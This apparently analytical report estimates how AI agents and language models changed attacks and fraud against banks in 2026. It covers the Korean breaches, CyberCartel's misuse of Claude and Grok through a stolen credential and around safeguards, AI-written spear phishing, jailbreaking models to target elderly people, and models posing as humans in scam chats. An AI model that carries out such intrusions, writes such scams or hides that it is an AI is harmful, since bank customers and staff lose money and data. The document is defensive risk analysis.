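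CrowdStrike thinks ARTEX probably carried out the break-ins. According to AhnLab, a Korean security company, people in the country's security industry found traces of the tool on a web server used in the attacks. But HeadTopics' *한국과 일본 뚫린 개인정보 유출, 해커가 노린 외부 노출 부가 서비스* reports that investigators were still working out how large a part the tool had played.

### How many firms, and how many people?

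Published totals for the Korean breaches range from seven firms to 37. Most of the difference comes from what each total covers.

| Date in 2026 | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 October | 7 firms, more than 67,000 people | Breached firms where the authorities found the same attacker's address |
| 7 October | At least 9 banks | Known targets, whether or not the attacker got in |
| 14 October | 16 firms, about 100,000 records | Breaches since the start of the month that regulators suspected were the work of AI agents |
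| 5 November | 37 firms, 40 incidents, more than 470,000 records | All data leaks that financial firms had reported since 30 September |

The nine targets probably include Woori Bank and NH NongHyup Bank, which blocked the attempts against them. The totals for 14 October come from The Korea Times' *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (2026), and regulators were then still investigating whether one group was responsible. The November totals come from the Financial Services Commission (FSC), the main financial regulator, and appear in The Korea Times' *Over 470,000 pieces of personal data leaked from 37 financial firms* (2026). They cover the whole sector, so it would be wrong to attribute all 470,000 records to one attacker or to AI.

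Individual banks also revised their figures. KB Kookmin Bank first reported 119 people, but Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hacks spread from banks to brokerage, asset manager and crypto exchange* later gave 2,210. The same article gave 43,246 for Yegaram Savings Bank and 25,729 for Shinhan. With these revisions, the first seven firms' figures total about 73,600 people. That is probably the best available estimate for the attacker CrowdStrike described, although the FBI was still using 67,000 in mid-November.

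The sector-wide total also kept growing. The FSC's count ended on 3 November, according to VietTimes' *Ngành tài chính Hàn Quốc bị tấn công mạng quy mô lớn*. Over the next two days, an intruder got into Mirae Asset Securities and took data on about 39,000 customers, staff and contractors, according to The Korea Times' *Leak exposes personal info of 39,000 Mirae Asset Securities customers, employees* (2026).

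Accounts of the stolen data conflict too. In November, The Korea Times reported the FSC as saying that the leaks included no names, national identification numbers or account numbers. But in October the FSC had listed names and identification numbers among the stolen data, and VietTimes, citing the Yonhap news agency, reported that account numbers were stolen as well. The FSC probably meant only that nobody could make a payment with the stolen data alone.

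Thieves also took about 1 billion won ($745,000) from some of the smaller firms, but no customers lost money. A Korean ring that operated from 2023 to 2025 took 39 times as much from 16 people, according to KBS World's *Group Arrested on Suspicion of Stealing Personal Info*. The article does not mention AI. The autumn attacks reached an unusually large number of firms, but the direct losses were small.

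### What AI changed in the Korean attacks

Lim Jong-in, a professor of information security at Korea University, thinks human hackers would have needed weeks, if not months, to plan and carry out attacks on this scale. His estimate, in The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026), compares AI with people working largely by hand. But criminals already had software that scans many companies for known flaws, so AI probably saves them less time than that comparison suggests.

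AI probably did less to raise the chance of success at each firm, because a competent human could also have broken into systems with such weak security. Regulators checked 555 financial firms in early October and found security deficiencies at 130 of them, including missing patches and no round-the-clock monitoring. The Korean victims lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in, according to an FBI advisory of 13 November described in IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks*.

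Shinhan and Yegaram account for about 94% of the people affected at the first seven firms, so a human attacker who broke into only those two would have taken almost as much data. But that attacker would not have known in advance which firms had both weak protection and many customer records, and agents made it easy to try many firms.

The banks were also slow to notice the break-ins. Shinhan took more than 15 hours, Hana Bank almost 42 and KB Kookmin almost 68, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *From banks to lenders, suspected AI hacks expose cracks in Korea's*. A typical agent in AISI's Zero Energy test needed about 15 hours to take over the whole network, so it might have finished before any of these banks noticed. Their security teams may have been watching core systems more closely than the ones the attacker chose. Having too few security staff may also have slowed detection, since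 KB Kookmin had only 17 dedicated security specialists among 1,673 IT employees, according to The Korea Times' *Banks ramp up cybersecurity budgets for 2027 following hacking spree* (2026).

### A before-and-after comparison from Seoul

Another Korean case gives a better idea of what attackers gain from AI, although its victims were mostly hospitals, private schools and other businesses. In October, Seoul police announced that they had arrested seven people over break-ins at more than 90 organisations. Segye Ilbo's *‘누구나 해킹’ 현실화… 비전공자가 AI로 개인정보 820만건 탈취* reports that the group began in September 2025 with an ordinary tool for finding flaws in websites. In late August 2026 its leader started using generative AI, including the same kind of autonomous tool used in the bank attacks. The group used AI in 60 of the break-ins.

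That leaves roughly 30 victims in the first 12 months, or 2.5 a month. Police arrested the leader on 15 October, about seven weeks after he started using AI, so the rate in those weeks was around 37 a month, about 15 times as high.

AI may not explain the whole increase. Over the same period, the leader became less choosy about his targets and gained a year's more practice, and police may find recent break-ins more easily than old ones. But even if these other factors had tripled the rate, AI would still have made the group about five times as productive.

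The leader's income did not grow to match. 조 reports in *AI로 개인정보 820만 건 유출…3억 6천 요구 일당 검거* that the group demanded 360 million won from 38 of its victims, and only one is known to have paid, giving 300,000 won (about $230). Police are still checking whether others paid in secret. The leader could use agents to break into more companies, but he still needed people to phone the victims and frighten them into paying.

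He had spent about three years at a security company, where his job was to carry out practice attacks. Segye Ilbo's headline nevertheless presents him as a man without a computing degree and his case as proof that anyone can now hack.

### CyberCartel

In October 2026 the security start-up Straiker reported that a criminal group called CyberCartel had used AI agents against more than 400 financial organisations in Latin America. According to Business Today, that figure counts targets, and Straiker has not confirmed that the group broke into all of them. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* nevertheless suggests that the group stole passwords from every one.

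Targets can far outnumber victims. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* describes a Chinese espionage group that used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and got into at least nine. Another China-aligned group used it to try to reach the systems of more than 2,250 customers of ConnectWise, a software supplier, and the security company Huntress identified at least 162 victims. Those are known success rates of roughly 5% and 7%. CyberCartel's rate could be higher or lower, but we shouldn't assume it breached every target.

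CyberCartel has been active since at least 2012. Darktrace's *Countering the Cartel* describes earlier attacks on users of banks and government services, especially in Mexico and Chile. It also warns that CyberCartel may share servers with another group, which makes it hard to tell which group carried out an attack. Whichever group was responsible, experienced criminals were attacking bank customers in the region long before they had AI agents.

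The group used Claude, Grok and an agent from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It reached Claude through a compromised credential, so the account probably belonged to a genuine customer. Anthropic has since revoked the credential. The agents collected passwords and customer data and got into some bank accounts with little human help. Straiker found a database with thousands of such records.

The attackers sometimes got past the models' safeguards, and when they couldn't, they used attack code written in advance. So CyberCartel would very probably have attacked Latin American banks without AI, but more slowly and with fewer targets. It is unclear how many fewer, because Straiker's findings, as reported, don't include a count of the group's attacks before it adopted agents.

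### SHADOW-AETHER-064

Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking* describes a campaign against financial organisations in Brazil that the security company has tracked since April 2026 under the name SHADOW-AETHER-064. Portuguese text in the attackers' files suggests a Portuguese-speaking person or group. Trend Micro could not identify the AI model the attackers used, so how they got access to it is unknown.

Trend Micro inferred that the attackers used AI agents because some of their scripts contained the kind of running commentary on decisions that agents produce. The agents searched for weak systems, explored the victims' internal networks and copied financial data. Trend Micro does not give the number of victims or records.

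The attackers also had custom software, including one tool that had reached its ninth version. Trend Micro thinks AI probably helped write these tools too, so they are much weaker evidence of the attackers' own skill than they would have been a few years ago.

In a similar campaign in Mexico, Spanish-speaking attackers treated their Claude agent as an assistant. They watched what it did and corrected it when it went off course, which takes some understanding of the job. The Brazilian attackers may have worked in the same way, but Trend Micro found no comparable conversations for them.

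A professional could have done most of the same tasks without AI. The agents saved time on reading code and configuration files, where a password left behind can be enough to get further into the network. They may also have made the attackers harder to detect, because security software recognises well-known hacking tools more easily than newly written scripts. But the agents found no way deeper into the networks of some well-protected victims, and those attacks failed.

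### Novices or experienced groups?

The table sets out the most likely reading of each case.

| Case | Skill tier | What AI probably added |
|---|---|---|
| South Korean banks | Unknown | Many more firms attacked within days |
| Seoul arrests | Organised criminal group with a trained leader | Up to 15 times as many break-ins a month |
| CyberCartel | Organised criminal group | More targets and faster attacks |
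| SHADOW-AETHER-064 | Unknown, but probably not novices | Time saved, and perhaps a better chance of staying hidden |

None of these cases clearly shows a novice breaking into a bank. The Korean bank attacks come closest, and they would be much stronger evidence if police found that the culprit had no background in security. President Lee Jae Myung has already concluded that AI now lets people hack with ease "even without specialized skills", according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers suspected of using AI agents for cyberattacks on South Korean banks*.

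He may be right about what is possible. The FBI says ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on several targets at once. HeadTopics describes a test in which researchers gave the tool a short instruction that a complete beginner might type, and it broke into a web server without further help. RAND's retest with Claude Code produced a similar result. But these findings concern what the tools can do, and breaking into a test server is only part of attacking a bank.

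A case from outside banking may be stronger evidence that AI lets attackers do more than they otherwise could. Bloomberg's *Hackers Used AI to Breach 600 Firewalls in Weeks, Amazon Says* (2026) reports that a small group, or possibly one person, used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in five weeks. Amazon's researchers thought this would otherwise have required a larger and more skilled team. The attackers picked easy targets with weak passwords, and AWS describes their choice of victims as opportunistic. A bank with properly protected firewalls would probably have escaped.

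For now, the better-documented risk to banks is that experienced criminals can attack more of them. The two espionage campaigns with ARTEX suggest that state-backed teams use agents for the same purpose.

### Who reports the attacks, and what goes unseen

Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell security. CrowdStrike (2026) quotes one of its executives, Adam Meyers, as saying that "defenders have to meet AI with AI", and the company sells AI security products. The files it found can still be taken seriously, since police can check them against the banks' own records. Its broader claims about how much AI helped are harder to check and deserve more caution. Trend Micro's report is more convincing because it includes attacks that failed, though the company also has a commercial interest in its conclusion that good security still works.

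The most detailed evidence comes from attackers who were careless. The attacker in CrowdStrike's case left folders open, and the attackers in Mexico exposed their own server. More careful criminals leave less evidence, and those who run an open-weight model on their own machines may leave no sign that they used AI. The known cases therefore probably over-represent careless attackers and miss some of the most capable ones.

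Even complete logs can be misleading. Amazon's decoy systems recorded agents that it believed, with moderate confidence, were running on ARTEX. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks, Hospitals* reports that Amazon could not verify what the agents claimed to have achieved elsewhere. The Korean attacker also had a reason to exaggerate the campaign's results, because the attacker wanted a résumé that presented them.

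Many attacks never become public. By early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels on the open internet, and the FBI believes there are more behind firewalls. Some of these panels surely belong to people testing their own networks, but there are far more of them than the handful of campaigns anyone has described.

Failed attacks are missing from the evidence too, so the success rate is very hard to estimate. In the first days of the Korean campaign, seven of the nine known targets were breached (78%). But regulators warned roughly 500 financial firms about the malicious addresses. If the agents had tried all 500 and breached only those seven, with most of the others blocking them without noticing, the true rate would be 1.4%. A threat estimate based on 78% would then be more than 50 times too high.

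## Judging the effect on fraud and impersonation

A criminal may be able to take a bank's money without breaking into its systems, by persuading a customer to make a payment or an employee to approve one, or by passing an identity check as someone else. The criminal needs to be persuasive, fluent in the victim's language and patient enough to approach many people. Language models have been able to write convincing messages for years, so a fraudster probably gains less from the newest model than a hacker does.

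Most scams go through five stages, and AI helps much more at some than at others.

| Stage | Where AI help comes from | What criminals can use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Language models, including small open-weight ones | Manual research |
| Making contact | The same | Stock messages and rented phishing kits |
| Holding a conversation | Language models, so far mostly hosted ones | Workers with scripts |
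| Passing an identity check | Mainly specialised voice, image and face-swapping tools | Bought identity documents |
| Moving the money | Mostly neither | Accomplices' accounts, fake investment sites and cryptocurrency |

### Choosing targets and making contact

Phishing messages trick people into opening a link or giving away information. Spear phishing, which tailors the message to one person, works better, but a person used to have to research each target. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could do this research, in an experiment on 7,741 employees of a German university.

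Open-weight models researched 3,310 people and wrote each of them a personalized email without human help, and 10.0% clicked on the link. A senior security researcher spent seven minutes on each of another 100 emails, and 24.2% of the recipients clicked. The remaining recipients got a generic email, and about 4% clicked whether a person or a model had written it.

The raw comparison, in which the click rate for personalised emails was about two and a half times that for generic ones, probably overstates the effect of personalisation. The models could personalise emails only to people with information about them online, whereas most of the generic emails went to people without any. Czybik and colleagues also sent generic emails to 600 people who did have such information. Click rates in these groups ranged from 3.3% to 7.6%, depending on the email and on how much information was online. Their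 simple average is about 6%, and compared with that, personalisation less than doubled the click rate.

The researcher's emails worked much better than the models' but took far longer to produce. The researcher spent nearly 12 hours writing 100 emails, which brought in 24 clicks. In the same time, one graphics card could have produced about 930 emails for under $30. At a click rate of 10%, those would bring in about 93 clicks.

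Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, found no gap between AI and human experts. They divided 101 people into four groups. The click rate was 54% both for emails from human experts and for emails from a fully automated system, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing emails. Having a human check the AI's work raised the rate only to 56%. However, with about 25 people in each group, the true rates for AI and the experts could differ by more than 25 points in either direction. The participants had also signed up to receive marketing emails, while the university's staff knew that a phishing exercise was coming, which may explain much of the difference between this study's 54% and the university's 10%.

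Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation could make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. That figure comes from an economic model, and criminals' real earnings may not match it. The leader of the Seoul group broke into many more companies with AI but still earned very little.

A higher click rate may not matter much to an attacker who only wants a way into a bank through its staff. If each of n employees clicks with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one click is

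1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 50 employees receive the phishing email, the chance that at least one clicks is 95% at a click rate of 6% and 99.5% at 10%, so the attacker could expect a click either way. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the university experiment, advises organisations to plan on the assumption that phishing will eventually compromise some accounts. A higher click rate matters more in fraud against customers, because each additional victim brings the criminal more money.

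Older customers are a particular worry for banks. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 (11%) clicked at least once. The study included no human-written emails for comparison, so we can't calculate uplift from this result.

Models can also help catch phishing. The German university's commercial filter flagged only one of 3,949 test emails. Heiding and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, classified a different set of 381 emails with 97.25% accuracy and no false alarms. But an attacker can test drafts against the same model until one gets through, so a bank shouldn't expect that accuracy to last.

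### Holding the conversation

In a romance-baiting scam, a criminal befriends or courts someone online for weeks and then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations in Southeast Asia, many of them trafficked there and forced to take part. In one Myanmar division, 87% of the roughly 300 staff worked on finding victims and winning their trust, which is done almost entirely by typing messages.

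From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 people they interviewed in that period reported using ChatGPT every day. They used it to translate messages, polish the tone and draft replies, so workers could chat with victims in languages they didn't speak. Nobody described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Insiders said the main obstacle to full automation was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying to use a model through its API.

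Gressel and colleagues tested whether a model could do the workers' job. They had 22 volunteers chat with two partners for a week, without telling them that one was an AI agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers, compared with 18% for the human partners.

Those percentages amount to about ten and four people. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, far less practice than real scammers have. The two partners also recommended different apps, and installing a free app is a much smaller step than handing over one's savings. These results don't establish that models are better scammers than professionals. But most volunteers trusted the AI, and nearly all of the few who grew suspicious decided it was human, so models can probably take over much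 of the chatting.

### Passing an identity check

Banks check the identity of anyone who opens an account, phones about a payment or applies for a job. A criminal may pretend to be a real person or use a synthetic identity, an invented person who often has some real details. A language model can write the life story and help the criminal rehearse answers. The face and voice usually come from specialised tools, although some general-purpose models can now also produce speech and images.

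Gressel and colleagues found that scam operations routinely used face-swapping for short video calls. The operations also bought identity documents for their fake profiles at $70 to $100 each, so AI wasn't their only way to get a false identity.

A caller's voice is no longer a reliable check of identity. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 listeners did worse than chance at telling AI-generated scam calls from human recordings. They mistook AI voices for human ones and human voices for AI, often with some confidence. The sample is small, but a bank would be unwise to let staff approve a payment because they recognise the caller's voice.

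North Korean groups pose as both job applicants and recruiters. According to CrowdStrike's *2026 Financial Services Threat Landscape Report* (2026), one group doubled its operations and used AI-generated identities to get inside cryptocurrency exchanges, financial technology firms and consumer banks, typically by applying for jobs. Another tripled its pace while posing as recruiters, using AI-generated personas and fake video meetings to reach employees of financial technology firms.

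It is less clear how much of this growth came from AI. CrowdStrike's own summary, *Now Live* (2026), gives the same doubling and tripling but says only that AI tools "could make" such methods more efficient. The groups may also have hired more people. AI probably lets each worker apply for more jobs or pose as more recruiters, which would help a state-backed team short of skilled staff.

The amount stolen is poor evidence of what impersonation achieved. North Korean groups stole $2.02 billion in digital assets in 2025, 51% more than the year before. But $1.46 billion of that came from one theft by a different North Korean group, which got in through tampered software from a supplier.

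### Moving the money

To profit from a scam, criminals need somewhere to send the money and a way to hide where it went. A model can write instructions for the victim, but it doesn't supply accomplices with bank accounts. In the operations that Gressel and colleagues studied, senior staff took over once a victim was ready to invest, because managers thought this stage too important to leave to ordinary workers. The researchers expect people to keep doing this work even if AI takes over the earlier stages.

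A human also made the important decisions in the Mexican operation REF6045, which Elastic Security Labs (2026) described in July. The attackers infected the computers of people who used Mexican banks, payment companies and cryptocurrency exchanges. The malware alerted an operator when a victim opened a banking session. The operator chose which victims to pursue, and could divert their payments, take control of their computers or get them on the phone with a fake bank employee.

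Elastic concluded from comments in the code that a language model had written most of the software, but it could not tell which model. The code was crude, and the attackers protected their server so poorly that outsiders could read and change its list of targets. The operation still had victims, though Elastic does not report how many there were or how much the attackers stole.

Tarre (2026), in *Elastic finds AI-assisted banking fraud ring in Mexico*, takes the case as a sign that AI reduces the effort of building fraud tools. That is probably right, but a Mexican fraudster with few technical skills could also rent them. The security company Group-IB describes a locally made phishing service for rent, Balonx Sistema, and says that services of this kind threaten more than 20 financial institutions in the country. So the model may have saved REF6045's operator some rental fees and provided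 software better suited to the job. Someone still had to watch the screen and deal with victims, which limits how many people the operation can rob at once.

### What the fraud figures can show

Fraud statistics rarely identify which cases involved AI. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's internet crime centre, is a partial exception. Victims reported losses of $20.9 billion in 2025, and the FBI linked $893 million of that (4.3%) to AI.

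| Type of fraud | All reported losses | Losses linked to AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (fake payment requests to companies) | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Technical or customer support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and other abuse of trust | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |

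The AI share depends on what victims noticed and mentioned, and the FBI thinks many do not realise that AI was involved. The 2% for romance scams looks far too low, because every insider whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI used ChatGPT daily. The AI share may also include some frauds that did not use AI, for instance if a victim reports a fake investment in an AI company.

Many of these criminals would have defrauded the same people without AI, so the $893 million is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the losses AI caused. The FBI's figures for older victims cannot show a trend either, because they list no AI-related complaints for 2023 or 2024, when the FBI did not yet use that label.

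Complaints linked to AI had an average loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Investment fraud, where losses are large with or without AI, makes up a much bigger share of the AI-related complaints, so the higher average doesn't mean that AI doubles what a scammer can take. Outside investment fraud, the averages are close, at about $14,500 for complaints linked to AI and $13,100 for all complaints.

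For some of the frauds that matter most to banks, there is no figure for how many cases involve AI. The FBI received about 4,700 complaints about account takeovers, with losses of $360 million, and warns of criminals who pose as a bank's support staff to get into accounts. It does not say how many of these cases involved AI. Reported losses also capture little of the harm from false job applicants, because these applicants usually want access to a company's network, according to the FBI.

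### Which frauds access controls can reach

A frontier developer probably has most influence over tools like REF6045's, because someone has to ask for software that spies on bank customers, and a safeguard classifier can recognise many such requests. A fraudster who is refused might turn to an open-weight model or a rented kit, but switching would at least take time or money.

Scam conversations are harder to recognise. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 simulated romance-baiting dialogues through moderation tools from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The tools flagged some of them, but always because of an innocent message. The chats look like friendship until someone mentions money, and by then a human may have taken over from the AI. To spot the scam, a developer would have to look at the whole account, where one user might be keeping up dozens of similar friendships under different names.

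Developers could also stop their models from posing as people. When Gressel and colleagues told GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to play a human, none disclosed that it was an AI in any test. Cost limits scam operations, and account closures add to it, so better controls might slow automation. Falling prices and open-weight models will weaken that effect.

Frontier developers mostly can't control the use of AI to write phishing emails. The models in the university experiment ran on the researchers' own hardware at about $0.03 an email. Among hosted models, Heiding and Lermen found that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 complied least with requests to write scam messages aimed at older people, while each of the other four complied at least 70% of the time with one or more types of request. A fraudster needs only one model that complies, so restricting a frontier model withholds only its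 advantage over the open ones. If a frontier model could match the security researcher, that advantage would be a click rate of 24% instead of 10%. Frontier developers also can't control voice cloning and face-swapping done with other companies' tools.

Banks can stop a payment whether a person or an AI wrote the message that prompted it. One of the volunteers who clicked in Heiding and Lermen's test, an 85-year-old retired doctor, had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but the bank declined the transaction. Banks can also delay unusual payments to new recipients, and staff can call a number already on file before acting on a request, neither of which requires anyone to recognise an AI-generated voice.

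Payment checks work less well when victims believe the scam and insist on paying. Cryptocurrency makes the checks even less effective, because a bank may see only a transfer to a legitimate exchange. Using FBI data, ASIS International (2026), an association of security professionals, reports that 72% of investment frauds involved cryptocurrency. A bank has more time to check job applicants, and can require them to meet in person before it gives them access to its systems.

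## Estimating how far the threat to a bank has risen

A bank can estimate the threat it faces in four steps. The first three are a simplified version of the yearly damage model by Murray and colleagues, in which the bank estimates three numbers and multiplies them:

expected loss = attempts × chance of success × loss per success

The last step is to work out how many other institutions the same attack would hit. The formula leaves this out, and it matters a great deal to the financial system.

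A hypothetical bank faces 20 serious attempts to breach it a year. Each has a 0.1% chance of success, and a success costs the bank $10 million. The bank should expect 0.02 breaches a year, or one every 50 years, and an average loss of $200,000 a year. These numbers are invented to show which changes matter most.

### What an attack has to earn

The number of attempts depends partly on whether they pay. An attacker who only wants money has reason to continue as long as the average gain covers the cost. If an attempt costs C and a success brings in G, the lowest chance of success at which it pays is

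break-even chance = C ÷ G

Aldasoro and colleagues base their cost figures on an attack that uses about 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The table applies the midpoint of each of their price ranges to an attack that would bring in $50,000.

| Model | Cost of one attempt | Break-even chance | Attempts per success at that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | $7,500 | 15% | About 7 |
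| Other frontier models | $1,500 | 3% | About 33 |
| Cheapest models | $75 | 0.15% | About 667 |

The cheapest models are weaker. If one costs a hundredth as much as an expensive model but succeeds less than a hundredth as often, the expensive model costs less per success.

The table also leaves out the attacker's time and the risk of arrest. Suppose each attempt takes $400 worth of work and carries a 0.5% chance of an arrest that the attacker would pay $200,000 to avoid. That adds $1,400 to every attempt, whichever model the attacker uses. The chance of success needed to break even becomes 17.8% with Mythos Preview and about 3% with the cheapest models, so a hundredfold difference in price leads to a sixfold difference in that chance. Once models are cheap, further price cuts do little to encourage attackers who value their time and freedom.

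An attacker with a low chance of success also needs many targets. At a 0.15% chance per attempt, the attacker would need several hundred attempts to expect one success. South Korea's regulators, for instance, had only about 500 financial firms to warn in October. Each failed attempt may also alert the other firms.

The gain is even more uncertain than the cost. The Seoul group described earlier broke into more than 90 organisations and is known to have received about $230, or less than $3 per victim. At that rate even a $75 attempt would lose money. But thieves who can get a bank to send a payment may earn far more than $50,000, in which case the cost of even the most expensive model would be small by comparison.

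Prices have also changed since July. In December, a typical run in which GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's protected practice network cost $168. At that price, the break-even chance would be about 0.3%. Aldasoro and colleagues priced a different task, and AISI had switched off the model's safeguards. Still, the price of computing probably no longer deters anyone who can get an unrestricted frontier model. It never deterred attackers like CyberCartel, which used somebody else's account, or state-backed teams that want secrets more than money.

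### How much have attacks increased?

Breach records give a rough upper limit on how much AI had increased the number of successful attacks by early 2026. In the IBM study mentioned earlier, a quarter of malicious breaches in the year to February involved AI, so 75 of every 100 did not. Even if none of the other 25 would have happened without AI, it raised the total by a third, from 75 to 100.

The likely increase is smaller, because some of those attackers would have succeeded anyway. If AI made its users five times as productive, which is a cautious reading of the Seoul case, they would have managed five breaches without it. The total would then have risen from 80 to 100, or by 25%. More generally, if a share s of breaches involves AI and AI multiplies its users' output by k, the total has grown by a factor of

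1 ÷ (1 − s + s/k)

This limit could be too low. Investigators may miss the use of AI, and IBM's data end before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If the share of breaches involving AI has since reached half, AI could have at most doubled the number of breaches, and the fivefold assumption would give an increase of 67%. IBM's figures also cover all industries, and banks may differ from the average.

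More recent evidence from Europe points to many more attacks but few serious ones. Claudia Buch, who chairs the supervisory board of the European Central Bank (ECB), told the European Parliament on 1 December that attacks had risen considerably in number and intensity over the past year, according to Politis's *ΕΚΤ: Ανθεκτικές οι τράπεζες της Ευρωζώνης, αλλά αυξάνονται οι κίνδυνοι*. But CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026) reports that the ECB found malicious acts made up a fairly small share of major cyber incidents at euro-area banks between January 2025 and September 2026, and that most had little impact. The two findings are consistent if most of the additional attacks fail or reach nothing important.

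Longer trends are harder to connect to AI. Cyprus Mail's *Banks face growing cyber risks as AI and financial links raise concerns* (2026) cites the governor of Cyprus's central bank, who said there were about 800 publicly disclosed attacks worldwide in 2025, twice as many as in 2022. In the euro area, the number rose sixfold to almost 200. His figures include only attacks that had a political dimension or targeted critical infrastructure, so international conflict may explain much of the increase. They also stop before 2026, when models first completed whole attacks on practice networks.

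### The patching race

The chance that an attempt succeeds depends heavily on how many known flaws the bank has yet to fix. Researchers who find a serious flaw usually tell the software maker first, and often give it up to 90 days to prepare a patch before they publish. Attackers can study the patch to identify the flaw, but they used to need time to build a working exploit, which gave banks time to test and install the patch.

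According to the ESRB, frontier models can reportedly shorten the whole process to much less than a day. An attacker might then have a working exploit before a careful bank has finished testing the patch.

Banks also have more patches to install. Aldasoro and colleagues counted newly published critical flaws, those that score at least nine out of ten on the standard severity scale. The average rose from about seven a day in 2018–21 to ten a day in 2022–25, and to almost 20 a day between 1 April and 18 May 2026. Monthly security fixes to the Firefox browser rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

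Aldasoro and colleagues warn against attributing the whole increase in critical flaws to AI, because the software industry and the number of people looking for flaws have grown too. They also think Firefox's pace of fixes could fall again as the bugs run out. Each fix makes Firefox safer for people who install it. The latest count of critical flaws covers only seven weeks. Most newly published flaws are old ones that had gone unnoticed, so a jump in the count doesn't mean that software has become worse.

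Speed may matter more than the number of flaws. Suppose one in 20 critical flaws affects the hypothetical bank, which takes 14 days to test and install each patch.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Critical flaws published each day | 10 | 20 |
| New flaws affecting the bank | One every two days | One a day |
| Time attackers need to build an exploit | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time each flaw stays open to attack | 4 days | 13 days |
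| Flaws open to attack at a typical moment | 2 | 13 |

The number of flaws doubles in this example, but the bank's exposure grows 6.5 times. To get back to two open flaws, the bank would have to install every patch within three days instead of 14. Real exposure would grow less, since attackers don't exploit every flaw and a bank has more than one layer of defence.

Installing patches faster is also risky. In July 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed computers around the world, though no attacker was involved. The ESRB cites estimates that it cost the 500 largest American companies alone more than $5 billion. If one patch in 1,000 caused an outage after normal testing and one in 200 after rushed testing, a bank that installs a patch every day would go from about one outage every three years to almost two a year by rushing. The Bank of England shares this worry about faster patching, according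 to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026).

It therefore makes sense for banks to fix internet-facing systems quickly and to take more care with internal ones, which are harder for attackers to reach and where an outage could stop payments. But banks can't ignore minor internal flaws, because the ESRB warns that models can combine several of them into a serious attack. This makes it harder to decide which fixes can wait.

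### A range for one bank

The next table shows how the hypothetical bank's risk could change if attackers made five times as many attempts. The cost of a breach stays at $10 million.

| Assumption | Attempts a year | Breaches a year | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20 | 0.02 | $200,000 |
| The 80 extra attempts are a tenth as likely to succeed | 100 | 0.028 | $280,000 |
| All attempts are as good as before | 100 | 0.1 | $1 million |
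| All attempts are twice as likely to succeed, because the bank patches too slowly | 100 | 0.2 | $2 million |

The same increase in attempts raises the expected loss by 40% in one case and tenfold in another. The smaller increase seems more realistic for a well-defended bank, because it is close to the limit from IBM's data and the campaign against 600 firewalls depended on easy targets. Banks that patch slowly or let staff log in with only a password probably belong in the lower half of the table. My rough guess is that the expected loss rises by some tens of per cent for a strong bank and severalfold for a weak one, but both estimates are very uncertain.

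It is less clear whether AI makes each breach more expensive. A fast AI agent can reach more systems before a slow bank notices, but the direct losses in the Korean attacks were small. A few mild cases are also weak evidence about the average loss, because rare disasters can account for most of it. If 99 breaches cost $100,000 each and one costs $100 million, the average is $1.1 million, and the disaster accounts for 91% of the total. A bank could therefore go decades in which every breach costs far less than its true average.

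### When banks fail together

Suppose ten banks each have a 2% chance of a breach this year. On average, they will suffer 0.2 breaches in total, whether or not their risks are linked. If the risks are independent, the chance that all ten banks suffer a breach is 0.02¹⁰, which is effectively zero. If the whole risk comes from one supplier that all ten use, so that either all of them suffer a breach or none do, the chance that all ten do is 2%.

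| | Separate risks | Half from a shared supplier | All from a shared supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of breaches | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance of at least one | 18.3% | 10.6% | 2% |
| Chance of five or more | Less than one in a million | 1% | 2% |
| Chance of all ten | About 1 in 100 million billion | 1% | 2% |

Sharing a supplier makes a year without any breach more likely, so the ten banks may look safer than they are. No bank will see this effect in its own figures, because its risk is 2% in every column.

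A breach may also cost a bank more when other banks are breached at the same time. They would compete for the same few recovery specialists, and if a bank needed to borrow or redirect its payments, its usual partners might be in trouble too. If a breach costs a bank $10 million when it happens alone, but costs each bank $30 million when it hits all ten, the group's expected loss is about $2 million a year if the risks are separate and $6 million if the risk is fully shared.

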